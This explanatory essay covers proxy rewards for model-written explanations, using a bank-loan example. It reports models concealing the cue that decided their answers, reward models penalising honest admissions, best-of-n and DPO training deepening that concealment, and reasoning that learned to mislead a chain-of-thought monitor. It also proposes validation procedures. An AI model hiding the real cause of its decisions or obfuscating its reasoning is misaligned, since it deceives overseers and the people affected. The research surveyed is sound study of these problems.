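An explanation can be true, well written and useful for prediction and still omit the fact that mattered most. Jethani and colleagues show how this can happen even when training doesn't reward hiding that fact. For example, a bank might judge applicants from one district by their debts and everyone else by their job history, so that the district determines which rule applies. A selector can learn to highlight debts for the first group and job history for the second. Its predictor can then use the choice of highlighted field to apply the right rule, even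 though the explanation never mentions the district.

They tested this with artificial data in which one number determined which of two formulas produced the label. In theory, the best strategy for the jointly trained methods is to leave that number out of the explanation. Those methods included it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the method and dataset, while REAL-X included it every time. But on one dataset, 10.7% of the features that REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for two of the other methods.

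A model may also leave information out of a written explanation because an honest explanation would score lower. Ferreira and colleagues built two settings to study this. In each, the model is instructed not to use a cue that would help it give an answer the reward model scores highly.

- In *Math Book*, the model gets an algebra problem together with a short book of problems and solutions, which includes the solution to the problem it has to solve. The instructions tell it not to use the solutions.
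- In *BiasQA*, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. The sentence mentions someone's profession, such as a toolmaker, and the instructions tell the model not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

The researchers tested whether the model used the cue anyway by removing it and asking again. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Before any further training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model they tested, was already breaking the rule and rarely disclosing it. It solved 74.8% of the problems with the solution in the book and 56.7% without it, but only 1.6% of its explanations mentioned using the book.

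### Why the reward model favors silence

A reward model scores a response using only the question and the response itself, so it can't check how the model being trained reached its answer. Ferreira and colleagues had a larger model write three responses to each of 200 problems: a wrong answer, a right answer with an admission that the solutions had been used, and a right answer without that admission. One of their reward models, with 27 billion parameters, scored right answers lower when they included the admission. When the researchers removed the instruction not to use the solutions, right answers scored highly with or without the admission. The penalty therefore seems to have been for admitting to breaking a rule.

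Selecting responses by these scores made things worse. When the researchers took the highest-scoring of 16 responses instead of a single response, accuracy with the solution available rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using it fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Without the solution, the highest-scoring response was right 78.6% of the time. In BiasQA, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, while admissions rose by fewer percentage points, from 23.3% to 30.3%.

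They also trained the model with DPO, pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten responses. With the 27-billion-parameter reward model, the gap in accuracy with and without the solution grew from 18 to 24 percentage points, while admissions rose only to 4.3%.

### Telling the reward model about the cue

The remedy is to give the reward model the missing information. For each response, the language model answers a second time without the cue. If the answer changes, a program appends a statement such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the original response before the reward model scores it. The program does this even if the response already includes such a statement, so leaving it out no longer avoids the penalty.

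The researchers tried two versions. One adds the statement whenever the two answers differ, which requires no labels. The stricter version adds it only if the original answer is correct (or stereotyped) and the second one isn't, so it leaves the statement out when the model merely moved from one wrong answer to another.

With the best of 16 responses and the 27-billion-parameter reward model, the stricter version removed 41% of the gap between performance with and without the cue in Math Book, and 71% in BiasQA. The version without labels removed 9% and 32%. Adding the statement to every response as a control made little difference, so the benefit comes from knowing which responses depended on the cue.

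The next table gives the results of DPO training. An explanation counts as unfaithful if it doesn't mention using the cue and the answer is correct or stereotyped but changes when the cue is removed. The column headings give the size of the reward model in billions of parameters.

| Training | Math Book, 8B | Math Book, 27B | BiasQA, 8B | BiasQA, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 24.8% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
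| Ordinary scores | 25.7% | 27.2% | 13.2% | 20.8% |
| Statement if the answers differ | 24.5% | 28.3% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Stricter version | 22.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 12.3% |

These figures are for the model's single most probable response. The researchers also took the majority answer among 16 samples. Across both sets of results, the remedy lowered the unfaithful share in 14 of 16 comparisons. The improvement was large in BiasQA but small in Math Book, where the version without labels did slightly worse than ordinary scores with the larger reward model.

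A model can score better on this measure by admitting that it used the cue or by using it less. In Math Book, with the larger reward model and the stricter version, the model admitted using the solutions in 2.9% of its explanations, no more than with ordinary scores. But the accuracy gap shrank from 24 points to about 19, so the remedy had mostly undone the extra dependence that training had created.

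A lending example suggests why the effect can be weak. Suppose an officer refused an applicant because of the district, and the model would approve the loan if it ignored the district. The model earns 1 for matching the officer's decision and loses 0.5 if its explanation mentions the district.

| What the model does | Reward from the text alone | Reward after a second run without the district |
|---|---|---|
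| Uses the district, cites debt | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Uses the district and says so | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ignores the district, approves | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The second run removes the advantage of citing debt, but the model still earns the most reward by using the district. The bank would need a penalty larger than 1 to change that. Ferreira and colleagues' reward model similarly scored right answers above wrong ones, even when the right answers disclosed use of the solutions.

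The results are also somewhat noisy. The program compares single samples, and an answer can change by chance even if the cue had no effect. In a check of 100 responses, the model that looked for admissions agreed well with a person on Math Book (an F1 of 0.93) but less well on BiasQA (0.75), where it tended to flag admissions that weren't there. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results overall. On 300 software questions, the models trained on Math Book showed only slight signs that the remedy carries over.

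Ferreira and colleagues say that getting good altered inputs is a central challenge. Somebody has to know which cue to remove. Removing the district from a loan form is simple, but an applicant's address, school and employer may still reveal it. The researchers suggest having one language model check the input for a list of sensitive details and another rewrite it without those details. This would save labor but miss any detail not on the list.

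### When the explanation and the decision come apart

Rewarding only the explanation doesn't train the model to make a decision that agrees with it. As a result, Wang and colleagues' judge gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons. Rewarding the explanation and the decision together stops these contradictions, but it doesn't make the decision follow from the reasons.

When a reward measures agreement between explanation and decision, the model can earn it by changing its decisions to suit a simple explanation. Pres and colleagues' rule about the word "bomb" is an extreme case. A milder form is built into any system that decides only from the words it shows. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a classifier that read whole reviews was right 87.6% of the time, while the original selector and predictor, limited to a tenth of the words, were right 82.1%. At a bank, such a gap would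 mean about one more wrong decision in every 18, in exchange for shorter explanations. Jethani and colleagues deliberately made a similar trade on images, choosing the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping accuracy within 5% of a model given the whole image.

A bank could keep explanations from distorting the model's decisions by holding the decisions fixed and training only the explanations, as Pres and colleagues did in one version of their method. But then the explanations can't improve the decisions either.

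### Whether to score the reasoning at all

Many of these methods reward the text that the model writes before it decides. Researchers disagree about whether to do this. Supporters argue that leaving the reasoning unscored wastes a chance to improve it and may let it become empty on easy tasks. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added rewards for reasoning that mattered to the answer and that a verifier could follow, and both qualities generally improved.

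The case against scoring a model's reasoning starts from the fact that training shapes unscored reasoning only through the final answer. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), unscored reasoning may therefore contain information that a model's outputs "are explicitly rewarded against displaying", such as an intent to misbehave. An automated monitor can flag this for review. If a grader also punished such passages in training, the model could earn more reward by leaving them out, whether or not its behavior changed. Ferreira and colleagues' experiments show this incentive on a small scale. They also cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a monitor during training and found that the reasoning came to mislead it.

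OpenAI's general policy is not to grade a model's reasoning, but such a policy is easy to break by mistake. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses an OpenAI report that graders had scored reasoning during some of the training of recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful to monitors, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. A limited amount of accidental scoring may therefore do little harm, but this is weak support for scoring reasoning deliberately and for longer.

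Reasoning may also become less informative even when it isn't scored. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the current scale of leading models does not appear to make their reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor, and that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. But this general result could hide a decline on tasks that need little reasoning, like the one Yu and colleagues found with their puzzles. Loan decisions may well need little reasoning. OpenAI also found that asking the model follow-up questions and monitoring how it reasons about them improved monitoring further. A bank could, for example, ask what the model would have decided if the applicant had lived elsewhere.

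The two sides disagree less if one distinguishes between kinds of reward. A reward for reasoning that affects the answer does not depend on whether the reasoning reveals anything embarrassing, whereas a penalty for mentioning the district directly encourages concealment. Ferreira and colleagues' remedy falls between the two. It detects use of the cue from the model's behavior, but the reward still comes from a reward model that scores some admissions higher than others.

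A bank would probably be safer leaving the model's reasoning unscored and then training the model to write a separate explanation for the applicant. Rewards for clarity and accuracy would apply only to the explanation. This keeps the rewards from directly shaping the reasoning, but the same model writes both texts, so habits learned in one could spread to the other. The model could also act like Wang's narrator and give respectable reasons for a decision that something else determined. The bank would have to check the explanation by changing the application and running the model again, and it could use the unscored reasoning to decide which changes to try.

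| Failure | Exposed rewards | How the score rises | Repair | What the repair leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | A predictor's accuracy on text from a model it trained with | Position, punctuation or wording signals the decision | Train the predictor on random selections (Jethani and colleagues), check the leftover words, or attack the predictor (Liu and colleagues) | Free text has no obvious random selections, and an attacker can miss a code |
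| Pleasing the scorer | Scores from judges, ratings from people | Length, layout or a confident tone | Use several judges, or reward people's decisions | Judges share tastes, and decisions need known answers |
| Omitting the cause | Scores based on the text alone | A cue settles the decision and the text cites something else | Run the model again without the cue and tell the scorer (Ferreira and colleagues) | Cues that nobody tests, and penalties too small to change the decision |
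| Explanation and decision apart | Rewards for reasons alone, or for agreement | Approved reasons accompany any decision, or the decision rule becomes simpler | Require both to be right, or fix the decisions first | Reasons that never led to the decision, and accurate accounts of bad rules |

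## How to test whether a proxy tracks explanation quality

The simplest way to check a proxy reward is to have people rate a few hundred explanations and measure how well their ratings agree with the proxy's scores. This is worth doing, but it tests the proxy only on explanations the model writes before training. Training then pushes the model toward the explanations that score highest, and these may be so rare at first that they hardly affect the correlation.

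### A noisy proxy and one with a loophole

Best-of-*n* selection is a simple stand-in for training. The model writes *n* explanations and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

Suppose proxy scores and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, about what Hase and colleagues found between T5's scores and human scores for single explanations. With a perfect proxy, the best of 16 explanations would on average be 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical one. With this proxy, the gain is 0.3 times as large, a modest 0.53. Under these assumptions, choosing from more explanations always increases the average quality of the one selected.

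Suppose a proxy measures quality perfectly, except that it always gives the top score to explanations that cite an invented lending rule, and one explanation in a hundred does. The chance that at least one of *n* explanations cites the rule is 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which is 15% for 16 explanations and 92% for 256. Someone who checked 100 explanations before training would find, on average, about one that cites the rule, and would find none 37% of the time.

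The table compares the two proxies under the assumption that explanations with the invented rule score five standard deviations above the mean and are otherwise of average quality.

| Proxy | Correlation with quality | Gain in quality, best of 16 | Gain in quality, best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.77 | 2.83 |
| Noisy | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Perfect apart from the loophole | 0.89 | 1.50 | 0.22 |

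The proxy with the loophole has the higher correlation and is the better choice when selecting the best of 16. When selecting the best of 256, however, the noisy proxy gains almost four times as much.

### How reward models fail under optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to answer quality when a language model is optimized against a proxy reward. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", quality. They trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, to predict which of two answers the gold model preferred, then optimized a language model against these proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

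They express the gold score in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-*n* selection and for reinforcement learning, the formulas are

$$R_{\text{bon}}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α reflects how much optimization helps at first and β how quickly it starts to do harm. Under best-of-*n* selection, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance all of the gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on selections from up to 60,000.

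If the proxy's only fault were random noise, as with the noisy proxy in the table, the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the proxy's training data but no longer better once the model writes extremely long ones. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not help in their experiments. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on the settings.

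Training with DPO doesn't avoid the problem, even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a proxy makes very large errors often enough, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than it was at the start, even with a drift penalty. The reward models they examined did not seem to make such errors, but they warn that future rewards might.

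The choice of test examples also matters. Developers usually report how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly on a standard benchmark. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), this can mislead because the reward model scores only the trained model's own answers during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on the RewardBench2 benchmark was negatively correlated with how much training improved a language model. Accuracy on examples from the training set predicted improvement better. A bank should therefore test its proxy on its own model's explanations of its own files.

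### FRAME and its three requirements

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, proposed three requirements for measures based on simulatability:

1. The measure should give its highest score to a reference text that is as consistent as possible with the model's decision. They use the decision itself as this text.
2. The score should change when the text's meaning changes, but not when only its wording does.
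3. The score for the reference text should stay about the same whether the model is accurate or not. To test this, they varied the model's size and training data, and compared its correct decisions with its incorrect ones.

They tested four kinds of reader, the last of which they proposed themselves. The first was the model that made the decisions. The second was a separate reader trained to predict the correct label, as in Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith's measure. The third was a separate reader trained to predict the model's decision, much as in Hase and colleagues' measure. The fourth was also trained to predict the model's decision, but it started from random weights, with no previous training on language. The table gives results for e-SNLI in percentage points.

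| Reader | Score for the bare decision | Change when its meaning changes | Gap between correct and incorrect decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | −7.3 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| Trained on correct labels | −1.7 | 40.5 | 20.2 |
| Trained on the model's decisions | 9.1 | 5.2 | 33.0 |
| The same, without pretraining | 54.8 | 40.8 | 1.9 |

For a good proxy, the first two columns should be high and the last one low. The model itself fails as a reader because it already predicts its own decisions perfectly, so added text can only make its predictions worse. Both pretrained readers handle correct and incorrect decisions very differently. The untrained reader does best here, but on the two versions of CoS-E the reader trained on correct labels was much more sensitive to changes in meaning.

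The untrained reader probably scores high partly because it can't predict decisions from the case alone. A pretrained reader can predict most of them, so the text adds little.

The more serious problem is FRAME's first requirement, that the bare decision should score highest. When a loan is refused, this makes "refuse" the ideal explanation. LAS and RORA aim to stop this kind of text from scoring well, so a measure that successfully ignores leakage would fail the requirement. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their reference texts contain very little about anyone's reasoning, and conclude that researchers should move beyond such measures.

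A small study with five people shows the same difficulty. To imitate a reader without language training, Chan and colleagues replaced each letter with the next one in the alphabet, so "hello" became "ifmmp". The bare decision then scored 71.6, compared with 51.6 in ordinary English. But people reading the altered text can only match letter patterns and could not follow an argument about debt.

A bank can still use the other two requirements. It could replace the bare decision with an officer's sound explanation, then check whether the proxy responds to changes in meaning and treats correct and incorrect decisions alike.

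### Testing measures of faithfulness against known reasons

FRAME tests consistency with the decision. Testing a measure of faithfulness is harder because the tester has to know why the model made its decision. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made the reason known by editing facts stored in models. For example, one version of a model stores that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation that she is a researcher is therefore faithful only to the first version.

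A good measure *F* should prefer the faithful explanation *e* to the unfaithful one *e′*. With *Z* for the set of pairs, its score is

$$D(F)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(e,e')\in Z}\mathbb 1\big[F(e)>F(e')\big]$$

They tested seven measures on four tasks. Four of the measures edit the model's written reasoning and record how its confidence in the answer changes. CC-SHAP compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. The table gives results for fact-checking, where the edits worked best, and for multi-step questions; random choice would score 0.5.

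| Measure | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Several steps, Qwen | Several steps, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.490 | 0.540 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

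Only paraphrasing scored above 0.5 on every task with both models, but its lead over chance was statistically significant in only five of the eight tests. No measure was significantly better than chance on the questions with several steps. On fact-checking, replacing the reasoning with dots worked best for one model, but for the other only simulatability did worse. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that some models react to the strangeness of the altered text. Results did not consistently improve with larger models, up to 72 billion parameters.

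Simulatability's scores make it look far worse than it is, because the formula counts ties as failures. The two explanations about Rihanna tie because both lead a reader to predict "no". A measure that always tied would score 0, although it never prefers the wrong explanation. The result does confirm that predicting the original decision can't distinguish between two reasons for it. Asking the reader what the model would answer to "Is Rihanna a lawyer?" could distinguish between them, and Mayne and colleagues' test has this advantage because it uses similar cases.

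Another weakness is that the edits may not have worked. On a task about capital cities, the edited model assigned the higher probability to fewer than half of the supposedly faithful explanations.

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, avoid edits by building tasks whose output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have computed. They labeled 3,066 pieces of reasoning from ten models on 13 tasks. Most measures performed near chance, and they did worse on longer reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.70 for whole pieces of reasoning and 0.59 for single steps. Different measures achieved these scores, and neither worked reliably in other settings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) objects that the known reasons in such tests belong to specially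 constructed tasks, so the results may not apply elsewhere. That is a fair warning, but there is no obvious reason to trust a measure on other tasks if it fails on these.

Planting a hint in the question is easier, but the results are harder to interpret because someone has to decide whether the model's reasoning acknowledges using the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three automatic ways of deciding this and argues that the measured share of acknowledgments depends on the method. In a later paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), Zaman and Srivastava argue that failing to mention a hint doesn't by itself prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) instead tests new measures of faithfulness by giving a model its own earlier answer in advance, adding that an expert considers it right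 or wrong, and checking whether the measures respond as they should.

Experts can also judge the reasoning directly. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) contains over 300 pieces of reasoning that experts judged unfaithful, with the responsible steps marked. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people can't see how a model reached its decision, these labels are less reliable than those from edited models or constructed tasks.

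Training a model on one measure of faithfulness doesn't reliably improve its scores on others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models on one measure at a time. Among the four measures that work by altering the reasoning, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. Chance would give about 36 in each case. The measures therefore have something in common, but a gain on one is weak evidence of greater faithfulness.

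### A validation procedure for the bank

If the bank wants refusal letters that are sound and that state what determined its model's decision, it could test a proxy in seven steps.

1. *Name the target quality.* The bank has two targets here, soundness and faithfulness to the model, and must test each one. An officer's reasons can serve as a standard for soundness but not for how the model decided. This step catches proxies that measure something else, such as how convincing a letter is.

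2. *Score deliberately corrupted explanations.* The bank takes 200 sound explanations and damages copies of them. It might invent a bankruptcy, delete the missed payments, or replace the reasons with the Monday date or "the standard for approval". It also makes harmless copies with different wording or extra length. The proxy should prefer the original to each damaged copy and hardly react to the harmless ones. This catches rewards for leakage, false facts and padding before any training takes place.

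3. *Plant a known decision rule.* The bank relabels its files so that every application dated on a Monday is a refusal and every other one an approval, then trains a copy of the model on them. It changes the dates on some forms to confirm that the copy follows the rule. The Monday explanation is now the faithful one, and a measure of faithfulness should prefer it to the explanation about debt. This catches proxies that reward respectable reasons whatever the cause. An odd rule works best because, as Zhu and colleagues' artificial choices showed, a model may give the usual reasons anyway.

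4. *Compare with a system that only narrates.* A simple formula makes the decisions, and a language model that sees only the form and the decision writes the reasons. If these explanations earn as much reward, the reward is no evidence of faithfulness, which was Wang's objection. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison, and models' own explanations consistently predicted their behavior better than explanations by other models that had made the same decision. For soundness alone, a tie would simply mean that the bank could use the cheaper system.

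5. *Re-score with a held-out scorer during training.* A *held-out scorer* is a judge, reader or human panel that never contributes to the reward. Every hundred training steps, one from a different family of models scores explanations of the same 200 files. If its scores fall while the reward keeps rising, the bank should stop. This catches the kind of decline that Gao and colleagues measured, but not flaws that both scorers share.

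6. *Measure human decisions as well as ratings.* Officers decide new cases with or without the explanations, some of which argue for the wrong decision. Several senior officers settle the right answers beforehand. This catches explanations that people like but that lead them astray. The group without explanations, which the HD-RL trial lacked, is necessary to show whether they help at all.

7. *Repeat the tests after optimization.* The bank runs the earlier tests again on the trained model's explanations, especially the ones with the highest scores. This catches loopholes that were too rare to notice before training.

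Running the tests in this order saves money, because the corrupted explanations and the planted rule can expose a bad proxy before the bank pays for a full training run or takes up much of its officers' time. If the last step reveals a loophole, the bank can collect new judgements and retrain the proxy. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a run into *k* stages with a fresh proxy for each adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score, though this assumes that α and β are the same in every stage.

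### How much human annotation this takes

People can find a loophole with fewer judgements if they read the explanations the proxy scores highest. If 1% of explanations cite an invented rule, an officer would have to read about 300 random ones to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the officer reads only the highest-scoring explanation from each set of 16, reading 20 is enough, because about 15% of them contain the rule.

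Measuring explanation quality takes more data. With 100 rated explanations, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.47, so the bank would barely know whether its proxy was useful. If people prefer the trained model's explanations 55% of the time, the bank needs almost 800 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of showing that the preference isn't luck.

Loan officers could explain 300 decisions in 25 hours at five minutes each, roughly the time He, Qi and colleagues' annotators needed to talk through their reasons. Training a reward model on human judgements takes far more data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest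 achievable gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before. Both studies used a model's preferences in place of people's, so the numbers may differ for loan officers.

A validation set can detect bad explanations, but it doesn't teach the model to write better ones. To train on human reasons as well, the bank could use 64 of its 300 explanations as worked examples before reinforcement learning, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did, and keep the other 236 for testing. It should set some of those 236 aside until the end, because if it tries twenty versions of the reward and keeps the one that does best on the test set, it has begun to optimize against that set too.

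A small validation set is less useful for finding out why the officers decided as they did. If an officer turned someone down because of their district and wrote "debt", a model that writes "debt" will pass. To detect this kind of bias, the bank could give its officers invented applications that differ only in the district, and compare the approval rates. If officers normally approve 20%, the bank would need about 1,800 decisions on each version to detect a difference as small as 3.7 percentage points, the size of the religion effect that Arcuschin and colleagues found in a model. Three hundred written reasons could not reveal a bias of that size, even if every officer were honest about the reasons they knew of.
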